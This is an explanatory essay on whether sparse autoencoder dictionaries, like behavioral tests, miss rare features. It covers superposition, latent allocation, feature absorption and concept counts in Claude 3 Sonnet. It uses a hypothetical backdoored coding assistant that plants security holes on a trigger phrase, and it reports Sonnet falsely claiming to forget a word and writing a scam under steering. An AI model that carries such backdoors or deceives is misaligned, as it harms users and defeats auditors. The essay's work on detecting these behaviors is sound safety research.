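# Do learned feature dictionaries share the blind spots of behavioral testing?

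## How feature dictionaries and behavioral tests each depend on a sample of text

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Nobody writes the rules it follows, so its developers have to find out afterwards what it will do. They mostly do this through behavioral testing, giving the model inputs and judging the outputs. A smaller line of work, mechanistic interpretability, tries to establish what the model's internal numbers represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) compares this turn inward to psychology's move from behaviorism, which studied only observable behavior, to cognitive neuroscience.

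A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a prominent tool for looking inside a model, is a separate network that breaks the model's internal numbers into a long list of components, many of which people can recognize as concepts. Safety researchers took an interest in SAEs partly because such a list might expose a danger that no test input had provoked. But an SAE learns its list from the numbers a model produces while processing a sample of text, just as behavioral testing depends on a sample of prompts. A concept that never comes up in the text may be missing from the list.

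### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, called the activation at that layer. A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors that researchers think the model uses for one concept. A standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty each had its own direction.

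*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation as the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The features may be complicated functions of the input, and only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The definition of a feature remains unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not commit to any. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. They accept that some of these may match no human concept, which would make them hard to assess in a safety inspection.

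Features would be easy to list if each had its own neuron (a single position in the activation vector), but often they do not. Bereska and Gavves give the example of one neuron that responds to both pictures of cats and pictures of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Superposition causes interference, because an active feature makes every feature that overlaps with it look slightly active too. Interference stays small when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they are then rarely active together.

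Elhage and colleagues showed this in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when the features became sparse. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, though they suspected that superposition itself does. They also observed that language models have information about people who are only modestly well known, including several of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. If they are right about superposition, it is what lets a model represent many rare things.

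### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo superposition after the fact. It has two layers. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the few that are not. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. With the symbols slightly simplified, training adjusts the SAE to make this quantity as small as possible:

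$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\;\Big\|\,\mathbf{x} - \Big(\mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big)\Big\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\;\right], \qquad f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here **x** is an activation, and *F* is the number of latents, the units of the SAE. For each latent *i*, the encoder takes the dot product of **x** with a vector **e**ᵢ, adds an offset *c*ᵢ, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, *f*ᵢ(**x**), is the latent's strength on that activation. The decoder has a direction **d**ᵢ for each latent and one constant vector **b**. It rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction by its latent's strength and adding the results to **b**. The dictionary is the full set of directions.

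The expression before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The expression after it is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strengths of the active latents. Each strength is multiplied by the length of its direction, ‖**d**ᵢ‖₂, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and stretching every direction to compensate. The constant λ sets how much reconstruction error is traded for fewer active latents. The symbol 𝔼 with the subscript **x** means an average over all the activations in the training run.

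Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Inspecting only the latents cannot reveal what is in the rest. A latent also may not match a feature of the model. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers must estimate them and check the estimates indirectly. They cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several of the usual checks.

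The training formula is an average over activations from whatever text somebody chose to run through the model. A pattern that never occurs in that text adds nothing to the average, and a rare one adds very little, even if it is meaningful or dangerous. Training therefore favors common features.

### Testing by sampling, and the hope of a complete list

Behavioral testing also averages over a sample of inputs. A tester writes the inputs, draws them from records of real use, or has another model generate them. The tester then runs the model and has a person or a grading program judge each output. The results apply to the inputs tried and, with some statistics, to the population they came from. Safety requires a stronger claim. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the aims of the field, Olah (2023) writes that one would like to claim that a model will never lie, whereas machine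 learning normally deals in expected values over a distribution of inputs.

Suppose a coding assistant writes sound programs unless a rare trigger phrase appears anywhere in its input, in which case it inserts a security hole into the code. A tester who does not know the phrase can read thousands of programs and find nothing wrong. Bereska and Gavves recommend deliberately planted triggers as a test case for interpretability, but caution that a planted trigger usually changes behavior at once, while real deception might develop gradually and stay internal at first. The coding assistant is an easy case in that respect.

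Coverage is the share of a model's possible behaviors that a behavioral test's inputs bring out, or the share of the model's features that a dictionary's latents reveal. Researchers don't know the total number of either. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Sonnet contains and thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all. In practice, then, researchers can only measure coverage against behaviors and features they already know the model has.

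Enumerative safety aims to do better than behavioral testing by listing every feature a model has and checking that none of them is dangerous. Elhage and colleagues describe such a list as a universal quantifier over the basic units of the network's computation, and as a way to catch "unknown unknowns". They had reason to think it would spare the auditor the search for the bad input, because in a network without superposition each feature is a neuron, and the auditor can go through the neurons one by one without running any text. The neuron that recognizes the coding assistant's phrase would be among them, whether or not anyone ever typed the phrase. Olah adds that the space of possible activations grows exponentially with its dimensions, too fast for anyone to search it point by point, so he hopes to split it into features that people can reason about separately.

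When features are in superposition, there is no existing list of them to examine. Dictionary learning produces one by training on activations, which come from running the model on text. Enumerating a real model's features this way therefore loses the independence from inputs that made enumeration attractive.

Its proponents acknowledged other difficulties. Elhage and colleagues noted that a model which represents the world must also represent unsavory behavior, so researchers should not hope to find that "there is no deception feature." A more useful finding would be that deception features play no part in certain circuits, the connected groups of features that carry out a computation. They also wanted accounts of a model that hold beyond any one distribution of inputs. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative.

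### Where text enters an audit

A dictionary first depends on a sample of text during its training. Templeton and colleagues used a text-only dataset that resembled parts of Sonnet's own training data. It contained no images and no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with customers. If the phrase that triggers the coding assistant's misbehavior is absent from such a dataset, no activations from it enter the average loss that training minimizes, so training does not favor devoting a latent to it. Templeton and colleagues did find latents for security vulnerabilities and backdoors in code, since people write about both. A dictionary could therefore contain a latent for the vulnerability but none for the phrase that triggers it.

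A new latent has no name, and researchers use text again to give it one. Templeton and colleagues looked at the 20 excerpts in their dataset that activated a latent most strongly, and for larger numbers of latents they had a language model write the descriptions. When a latent was strongly active, its label usually described the text correctly. They had more difficulty measuring how reliably a latent responds whenever its supposed concept is present. One latent's label depended on which inputs they thought to try. It responded to a misspelled variable in a Python program, to the same mistake in two other programming languages and to a division by zero, but not to a typo in English prose, so they concluded that it represents errors in code generally.

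Another latent looked like one for dialogue because its strongest examples included interviews and lines spoken by game characters. But it was also strongly active on the customer-facing chat format, which the dataset lacked. After the researchers forced the latent to a negative value, Sonnet claimed to be a person when asked who it was. They speculate that the latent is important to the model's assistant persona, which nobody could have learned from the excerpts alone. For the coding assistant, the risk is that a latent weakly active on the rare phrase and strongly active on a common one will be labeled for the common one.

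Even a correct latent with a correct label doesn't help an auditor who checks it on the wrong transcripts. Templeton and colleagues were unsurprised to find latents for deception and betrayal, because the training data contains many such stories. They thought the more interesting question was when those latents become active, and answering it requires choosing inputs. In their case study they asked Sonnet to forget a word, knowing that it would reliably claim, falsely, to have done so. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the answer, and when they raised it to twice its maximum value, the model said that it could not forget the word. An auditor who has no prompt known to cause a failure, and who reads latents on a thousand ordinary coding sessions instead, would find the vulnerability latent inactive and would be in much the same position as the tester who reads the programs.

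Steering partly avoids this problem because researchers can set a latent's strength by hand, without an input that would activate it. Templeton and colleagues raised a latent for scam emails to ten times its maximum, and Sonnet wrote a scam that it would otherwise have refused to write. This shows that Sonnet can write scams, but any model that has read enough of them probably can too. It doesn't show which inputs, if any, would trigger the behavior in use.

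### Three separate claims about shared blind spots

Feature dictionaries and behavioral tests both use samples of text, but the conclusion that they therefore have the same blind spots depends on at least three unstated claims.

The weakest claim is that a dictionary depends on the text used to train it, so different text run through the same model would yield a different dictionary. The training formula guarantees some dependence, but how much is an empirical question, and the effect is easy to confuse with gaps in what the model learned. Templeton and colleagues used text so similar to Sonnet's own training data that they could not tell whether a missing concept was too rare in the dictionary's sample or in the model's training data. More text about the concept might repair the first kind of gap, but it would do much less if the model had barely learned the concept.

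Although dictionaries and behavioral tests both depend on a sample of text, they need not miss the same things, because the two samples may differ. A large scrape of web pages might contain the coding assistant's phrase even if no tester would think of typing it, and a tester might try odd strings that no web page contains. A dictionary can also leave a feature in the reconstruction error even when its training text is full of examples, whereas a test that provokes the behavior detects it however the model stores it. Latents sometimes respond to inputs unlike anything in their training text. The latents in Sonnet, for example, were learned from text alone but also responded to images.

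The strongest claim is that a dictionary needs as much effort as a test suite to reveal something of a given rarity. But the two kinds of effort are measured in different units. Each test requires an output and a judgment of that output, while a dictionary requires only enough computing power to run text through the model and train enough latents. That can still be a lot of computation. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in every layer of a model would take much more than training the model had. They also stressed that the dictionary only has to be trained once, after which a search for a particular concept takes one or a few well-chosen prompts. Even if both methods miss the coding assistant's phrase today, they could differ enormously in how many tokens, latents or graded programs they would need to find it.

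## Why dictionary training favors frequent features

Training divides a dictionary's latents among the model's features. How many latents the dictionary needs before one matches something as rare as the coding assistant's trigger phrase depends on that division. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derived the division that an ideally trained SAE would reach, but their assumptions may not hold in real models.

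### Dividing the latents among the features

Let *p*ᵢ be the activation frequency of feature *i*, meaning the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent is active only when one particular feature is present, that the latent's direction lies in the part of the space which that feature uses, and that the parts used by different features are perpendicular. The loss on a token then splits into separate pieces. The sparsity penalty is a sum over latents, and each latent belongs to a single feature. The reconstruction error is a squared length, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared length of a sum of perpendicular vectors is the sum of their squared lengths. The loss on a token is therefore the sum of the losses that each feature present would have caused on its own. Averaging over tokens weights each feature by its frequency:

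$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here *N* is the total number of latents, *n*ᵢ is the number devoted to feature *i*, and *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ) is the average loss on that feature when it is present. Training the SAE perfectly means choosing the *n*ᵢ that minimize the sum.

The simplest case is a feature that is either absent or present with a strength of exactly 1. When the feature is present, the reconstruction error is 1 if the SAE has no latent for it. With one latent, the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, and the only loss is the sparsity penalty λ, which is less than 1. Further latents bring no improvement. A latent for feature *i*, which appears on a fraction *p*ᵢ of tokens, therefore lowers the average loss by *p*ᵢ(1 − λ), and the best use of *N* latents is one for each of the *N* most frequent features. If λ is 0.1, a latent for a feature on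 one token in a hundred lowers the loss by 0.009, while a latent for a feature on one token in a million lowers it by 0.0000009. The trigger phrase gets a latent only when every more frequent feature already has one.

A feature's strength also matters, though Michaud and colleagues leave it out of this simple case. The error from ignoring a feature grows with the square of its strength, so if the penalty is small, a feature ten times as strong as another can be a hundred times rarer and rank about the same. Features are therefore ranked by frequency only when their strengths are similar.

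The same reasoning accounts for a regularity that researchers had already observed in SAEs, a scaling law in which the loss falls as a power of the number of latents. Suppose that frequencies themselves follow a power law, so that the feature of rank *i* has frequency *c* · *i*^−(1+α) for some positive constants *c* and α. With one latent on each of the top *N* features, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}[\mathcal{L}] = \lambda\sum_i p_i + (1-\lambda)\sum_{i>N} p_i, \qquad \sum_{i>N} p_i \approx \frac{c}{\alpha}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

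Adding latents cannot lower the first term. The second term is the combined frequency of the features left out, and it shrinks as *N*^−α. With α at 0.5, a hundred times more latents cut the second term by a factor of ten and extend the dictionary to features a thousand times rarer. A feature that appears on one token in a billion contributes at most about a billionth to the average loss, so a dictionary with excellent reconstruction may still lack it.

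Michaud and colleagues accept the assumptions "for the sake of expedience" and admit that real features violate them. The assumption that features are perpendicular is particularly doubtful in a model that uses superposition. Still, Templeton and colleagues found that their Sonnet dictionaries acquired latents for concepts roughly in order of frequency, with a measurable threshold, as the simple model predicts.

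### Features that vary along a curve or surface

Some features may have more than one dimension. For example, a model might represent the day of the week as a position on a circle, so that no single direction captures it. Michaud and colleagues call such a feature a feature manifold. They trained small SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen. With many latents, each one covers a short arc and its direction almost exactly matches the directions of the points in that arc, so the SAE can rebuild a point using fewer or weaker latents. They call this tiling the manifold.

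Tiling is a problem for rare features because a latent placed on a common manifold may save more than a latent placed on an undiscovered feature. To see when, suppose that the loss on every feature falls as *n*^−β, where a small β means slow but long-lasting improvement. At the optimum, moving one latent from any feature to another must bring no gain, so the saving from the last latent must be equal everywhere. That saving is proportional to *p*ᵢ · *n*ᵢ^−(1+β), which gives

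$$n_i \propto p_i^{\,1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If α is smaller than β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as *N* to the power (1+β)/(1+α), and the share of latents that represent a new feature falls toward zero as *N* increases. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, the power is 0.7, so ten times as many latents represent only five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues took this mathematics from Ari Brill's model of how neural networks in general divide up their capacity.

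A single frequent manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated the optimal allocation when only the most frequent feature is a manifold and all the others are simple, with α at 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. A hand calculation with β at 0.05 gives about the same figure. In units of the top feature's frequency, the last of roughly 100 million latents on the manifold reduces the loss by about 0.05 × (10⁸)^−1.05, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A latent for a simple feature of rank *i* reduces it by *i*^−1.5, which drops to the same value near rank 3 million. Any rarer feature, including the trigger phrase, gets no latent because tiling the manifold slightly more finely reduces the loss more. The simulation computed an ideal allocation and did not involve training an SAE of that size.

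Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, since that depends on how steeply the frequencies of real features fall and on the shapes of real manifolds. To estimate the steepness, they ranked the latents by frequency in dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in one dictionary and −0.57 in another, which they read as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the power in their formula is −(1+α), so these slopes seem to imply a negative α, which would rule out the troublesome regime. I would not rely on either reading, because tiling would distort the frequencies of the latents, and a slope measured among fairly common latents may not continue into the rare ones.

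The evidence on shapes is more reassuring. On spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point is the same distance from the center, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05. When the distance from the center also varied, as it would if a feature could be present weakly or strongly, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. The SAE had learned a set of axes, with one latent for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this the more realistic case and probably the strongest argument that manifolds do little harm in practice. They also looked in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for tiling, which would produce many latents with nearly parallel directions, and found few such latents. An SAE they trained on an image-recognition model had a meaningful fraction of near-parallel latents, but these may have been duplicates.

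### Three reasons a feature can be missing

The allocation argument assumes perfect training on unlimited text. In practice, a dictionary can lack a feature because the feature never occurs in the training text, because the dictionary has too few latents to include it, or because the feature occurs too rarely for training to learn it. These gaps look the same to an auditor but have different remedies.

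Absence from the text is a matter of simple probability. Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in a billion and the training text has 400 million tokens. The expected number of occurrences is 400 million divided by a billion, or 0.4. If tokens were independent, the chance of no occurrence at all would be

$$(1-10^{-9})^{4\times10^{8}} \approx e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$$

So about two dictionaries in three would have no example to learn from, no matter how many latents they had. Real text makes this worse because rare words cluster. If every document that contains the phrase repeats it ten times, the expected number of such documents is 0.04, and the chance that the sample includes none rises to about 96%. Larger samples quickly reduce this risk. The bigger Gemma Scope dictionaries used 8 billion tokens, in which the same feature would occur eight times on average, and the chance of missing it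 would be about 1 in 3,000 if its occurrences were independent.

A dictionary with too few latents can miss a feature that occurs thousands of times. If the dictionary has a million latents and the feature ranks two-millionth, the optimal solution leaves the feature in the reconstruction error. Training on more text of the same kind does not help, because the feature's rank stays the same. A larger dictionary would learn the feature unless the extra latents went into tiling. Training on text in which the feature was more common would also work.

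Slow learning affects features that do occur and that an ideal dictionary would include. SAEs learn by gradient descent, which adjusts every direction slightly after each batch of text to reduce the loss. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out that when a feature is present on a share ρ of tokens, averaging over the batch multiplies the correction to its direction by ρ. If two directions are equally wrong, the one whose feature is a thousand times rarer therefore gets a correction a thousand times smaller. They proved that, under simplified conditions, the ratio of the slowest direction's learning time to the fastest's is at least the ratio of the most frequent feature's frequency to the rarest's. Most SAE training uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales each step according to the size of recent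 gradients. By their analysis, Adam removes only part of the disadvantage, and a thousandfold difference in frequency still leaves at least about a thirtyfold gap in learning time.

A latent can also stop learning. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a latent that activates too rarely receives almost no gradient and may become permanently inactive. A rare feature needs some latent to respond to its few examples, but a latent that responds to little else is at the greatest risk of becoming inactive before it learns the feature.

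In a real model, researchers usually can't tell which of these causes is responsible, because they don't know how often an undiscovered feature occurs. But they can vary training length and dictionary size separately. If a feature appears after more passes over the same text with the same number of latents, training had been too slow. If it appears only in a wider dictionary, limited capacity is the more likely cause. Neither change can recover a feature that never occurs in the training text.

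### Features that no amount of text can separate

Some failures would remain even with unlimited text, unlimited latents and perfect training. Suppose the trigger phrase appears in the training text only inside one company's copyright notice, and the notice never appears without it. If the model has a direction for each and both are always equally strong, the two directions appear in its activations only as a sum. One latent pointing along that sum reconstructs these activations perfectly, with a smaller sparsity penalty than two latents would have. More text would only add more copies of the same sum. An auditor would find this latent, see copyright notices in its strongest examples, and label it a copyright notice feature.

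Chen and colleagues model each activation as a combination of a few features with nonnegative strengths. They ask when the features are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them apart from their order, their scale and the splitting of a feature into narrower ones. One of their conditions is that, for any two features, the share of the first one's tokens on which the second is also present must be far below 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of features. In a simulation with 256 features, where 1/√*n* is about 6%, the share of features that their SAE recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached that level. With a million features the limit would be 0.1%, which ordinary concepts often exceed. For example, nearly every mention of Paris is also a mention of a city. Chen and colleagues use the condition to prove identifiability and do not show that recovery must fail beyond it,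 but the simulation suggests that the limit is close to the real one for their method.

Nested concepts such as Paris and city cause a distortion that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Their example is the word "short", which always starts with S. An ideal dictionary would activate two latents on it, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". But the SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leave the general latent inactive on that word. The reconstruction is just as good, with one active latent instead of two.

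They proved that the training loss rewards it. Take a general feature **f**₁ and a specific feature **f**₂ that occurs only when **f**₁ does, both of length 1 and perpendicular. Let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The general latent detects **f**₁ − δ**f**₂ and its direction in the dictionary is **f**₁. The specific latent detects **f**₂ and its direction is **f**₂ + δ**f**₁. When only the general feature is present, the general latent has strength 1 and rebuilds it. When both are present, the general latent has strength 1 − δ and the specific latent has strength 1, so the rebuilt activation is

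$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$$

which is exact for every δ. The average sparsity cost is *p*₁₁(2 − δ) + *p*₁₀, where *p*₁₁ is the frequency of both features together and *p*₁₀ that of the general one alone. It falls steadily as δ rises. If the general feature is present on 25% of tokens and the specific one on 5%, complete absorption lowers the cost from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof leaves out the factor for the length of each direction that Templeton and colleagues included in their penalty. Including it reduces the saving, with a cost of about 0.27 at complete absorption, but doesn't reverse it.

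Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on 100 million artificial activations, made from four known features with those same frequencies. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, more general one, the latent for the general feature did not fire wherever the specific feature was present. The effect was weaker but still present when the co-occurrence was 95%.

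Chanin and colleagues then tested SAEs for real language models on recognizing a token's first letter. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S was inactive on "short", while a latent for "short" was active. The "short" latent's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the general latent's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, which made up the difference. With the overlap removed, the "short" latent had no significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, so its effect had come from the overlap. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates how common absorption is, because it counts only cases in which the general latent is completely inactive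 and a single other latent dominates.

Adding latents, the remedy for missing capacity, therefore makes absorption worse. Absorption also creates a gap that behavioral testing doesn't have. Suppose an auditor monitors the coding assistant with a latent labeled "security vulnerability". If the dictionary also has a latent for one specific vulnerability, the general latent may be inactive on that one. A tester who reads the program could still spot the vulnerability, but the auditor could do so only by also monitoring the specific latent, which requires knowing that it exists.

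### What a better algorithm could repair

Slow learning is the most promising target for a better algorithm. Chen and colleagues designed one, Group Bias Adaptation, which directly controls how often each latent activates. It divides the latents into groups and gives each group a target frequency, starting at a value such as one token in ten and halving from one group to the next. Each latent has an offset that determines how easily it activates. During training, the algorithm regularly lowers the offset of any latent that is active more often than its target and raises the offset of any latent that is almost never active. Rare features then have latents suited to them from the start. In the simplified version that Chen and colleagues analyzed, a feature of frequency *f* tends to be learned by a latent whose target is between *f* and roughly √*f*.

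They also proved a recovery guarantee, which they believe is the first for an SAE training method. For every feature, with high probability, at least one latent points almost exactly along it after a small number of steps. The proof covers a simplified version of the algorithm with one group and fixed offsets. It assumes that feature directions are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, that each activation combines only a few features, and that features rarely co-occur. It also requires a very large number of latents, though three or fewer per feature were enough in simulations.

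For rare features the most restrictive assumption is balance, which requires every feature to occur nearly as often as the most frequent one, to within a factor that grows only slowly with the number of features. The guarantee therefore excludes most of the features that a safety auditor worries about. In the power law that Michaud and colleagues simulated, the thousandth feature is about 30,000 times rarer than the first. Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm without balance on 384 artificial features, half of them weaker or less frequent than the rest. With a single target frequency, recovery fell significantly once the rarer half occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the other half. With groups, the algorithm still learned a good portion of the rarer half when that ratio was below 0.1. Groups helped, but the test covered a far narrower range of frequencies than a language model's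 features do.

The algorithm's settings may also work against extremely rare features. In the experiments, it raised the offset of any latent that had been active on fewer than one token in a million in recent batches. A latent that had correctly learned a one-in-a-billion phrase would almost always fall below that threshold, so the rule would push it to respond to other things. Chen and colleagues meant the rule to prevent dead latents, but over any short stretch of text, a latent for a very rare feature looks the same as a dead one.

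Vafaii and colleagues tried to remove the disadvantage that rare features face in training. Their method, BeFOND, published in October 2026, replaces the encoder with a calculation that repeatedly revises the latents' strengths for each activation, so that a latent that explains part of the activation reduces the strength of overlapping ones. It learns the directions using natural gradients, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities the model assigns, not the numbers in the dictionary. For a rare feature, this amounts to dividing the correction by the feature's frequency, which cancels the multiplication by frequency that made the correction small. Vafaii and colleagues proved that all directions then improve at the same rate on a fixed batch of activations, provided that the latents' inferred strengths are held constant and the model's expected activation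 statistics exactly match the observed ones. Full training meets these conditions only approximately.

They tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial activations with known features that vary in frequency and are partly correlated. The dictionary had 16,384 latents for 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions, so lack of capacity could not explain a missing feature. BeFOND scored higher than every method they compared it with, both on recovering directions and on detecting the rarest quarter of the features. Separately tuned versions with ordinary gradients recovered the features less well, even with more training steps. This is good evidence that slow learning is a cause of missing features and that an algorithm can reduce it, at least when the activations are sums of fixed directions. BeFOND needs more computation for each activation.

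The results on a real model are encouraging. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, a BeFOND dictionary with about 524,000 latents matched the corresponding Gemma Scope dictionary at detecting labeled concepts after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. The two dictionaries used different preprocessing, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. The score also averages over 113 classification tasks without separating rare concepts from common ones, so only the results on artificial data directly support an advantage on rare features.

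A better algorithm can also recover some lost capacity by reviving dead latents or avoiding needless tiling. BeFOND, for example, had no dead latents in tests where Vafaii and colleagues varied the degree of superposition. But an algorithm that minimizes the same loss more exactly also comes closer to the allocation Michaud and colleagues derived, in which no feature below the cutoff gets a latent. Representing those features requires more latents or a different objective, such as a tilted one that gives extra weight to rare concepts.

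No algorithm can learn a feature that is absent from the training text, and more efficient training could make such absences more common if developers respond by using less text. BeFOND's full run on Gemma used 50 million tokens, and a feature active on one token in a billion has about a 95% chance of never occurring in a sample that size.

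## Counts of the concepts that trained dictionaries contain

If training favors frequent features, as Michaud and colleagues derived, a dictionary should contain the common concepts on any list and lack many of the rare ones. Templeton and colleagues checked this on Claude 3 Sonnet by compiling lists of concepts and counting how many had their own latent in each of their three dictionaries.

### How Templeton and colleagues counted

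For each concept, the researchers gave Sonnet a short prompt ending with its name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most strongly active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote a description of what activated each latent, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. A latent described as "Mentions of mid-20th century physicists" did not count as a Feynman latent, but one whose description added "especially Richard Feynman" just barely did.

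The lists covered chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each. Templeton and colleagues chose concepts that a single word expresses without much ambiguity and that vary widely in how often people write about them. They estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name, with a space on either side, appeared in a stand-in for the dictionaries' training text. This method overestimates the frequency of a few concepts, such as lead, because the word "lead" usually doesn't refer to the metal.

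The method could miss a latent that ranked sixth, or one with a poor description. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, warn that machine-written descriptions tend to be too broad, increasingly so as latents become more specific. In their example, a latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description covering every use of "stop" still scored well. In the Sonnet count, a latent that responded only to Feynman but was labeled "physicists" would have been recorded as missing.

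### The frequency threshold

For each dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have its own latent. This frequency threshold was always slightly lower than one divided by the number of alive latents. The number of alive latents was well below the number trained, especially in the largest dictionary:

| Latents trained | Share dead | Alive latents | One over alive latents |
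|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 token in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 token in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 token in 12 million |

The threshold was similar for elements, cities, animals and foods. When the researchers rescaled each dictionary's results by its number of alive latents, the three curves roughly coincided, rising in an S shape from concepts that almost never had a latent to concepts that almost always did. They speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary gives one latent to each feature in order of frequency, doubling the number of alive latents would halve the frequency of the rarest feature that gets one.

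The researchers also looked for latents for the boroughs of London. Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of individual streets in many areas, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. The behavioral test covered more boroughs than the dictionary with a single question, though asking it required knowing that London has boroughs.

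### Extrapolating to one token in a billion

Templeton and colleagues would expect to need a dictionary with on the order of a billion alive latents to find one specific to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is about 80 times as many alive latents as their largest dictionary had. They also reasoned that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a feature to learn it, the amount of training text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so the same recipe would take about 7,000 times as much compute.

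The text requirement may be smaller. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on models of the GPT-4 family until they stopped improving, and the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. At that rate, 80 times as many latents would need only about 17 times as much text. But they add that the trend must break eventually, because each latent would otherwise learn from a number of tokens approaching zero. They also judged improvement by average reconstruction, to which very rare features contribute almost nothing, so this measure may have stopped improving before the rarest latents had finished learning.

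The number of latents required could be lower or higher than estimated. The three dictionaries span only a twelvefold range of alive latents, and the extrapolation goes 80-fold beyond it. If feature frequencies fell more steeply beyond that range, with the exponent of 1.5 that Michaud and colleagues used in their simulation, about 230 million alive latents would be enough. If larger dictionaries used more of their latents to subdivide common concepts, even a billion would be too few. The Sonnet data fit the simple one-over-*n* rule within the measured range, which is the best reason to start from that rule.

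### What a missing latent does and does not mean

Templeton and colleagues attached two caveats to the threshold. The first is that the dictionaries' text resembles Sonnet's own training data, so a concept could be missing because it was too rare in either one. For the London boroughs, a gap in what Sonnet had learned seems less likely, since Sonnet could name them all, though it might represent some only weakly at the layer the researchers examined. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that holds the model fixed and changes the dictionary's text, as the refusal experiment does (see the controlled experiments below).

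The second caveat is that a concept without its own latent may still be present in the rebuilt activation, spread over several latents. The paper's example is New York City, which a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York State would together identify. This works just as well for reconstruction but is worse for an auditor, because each latent has a harmless label and she would have to think of checking them in combination.

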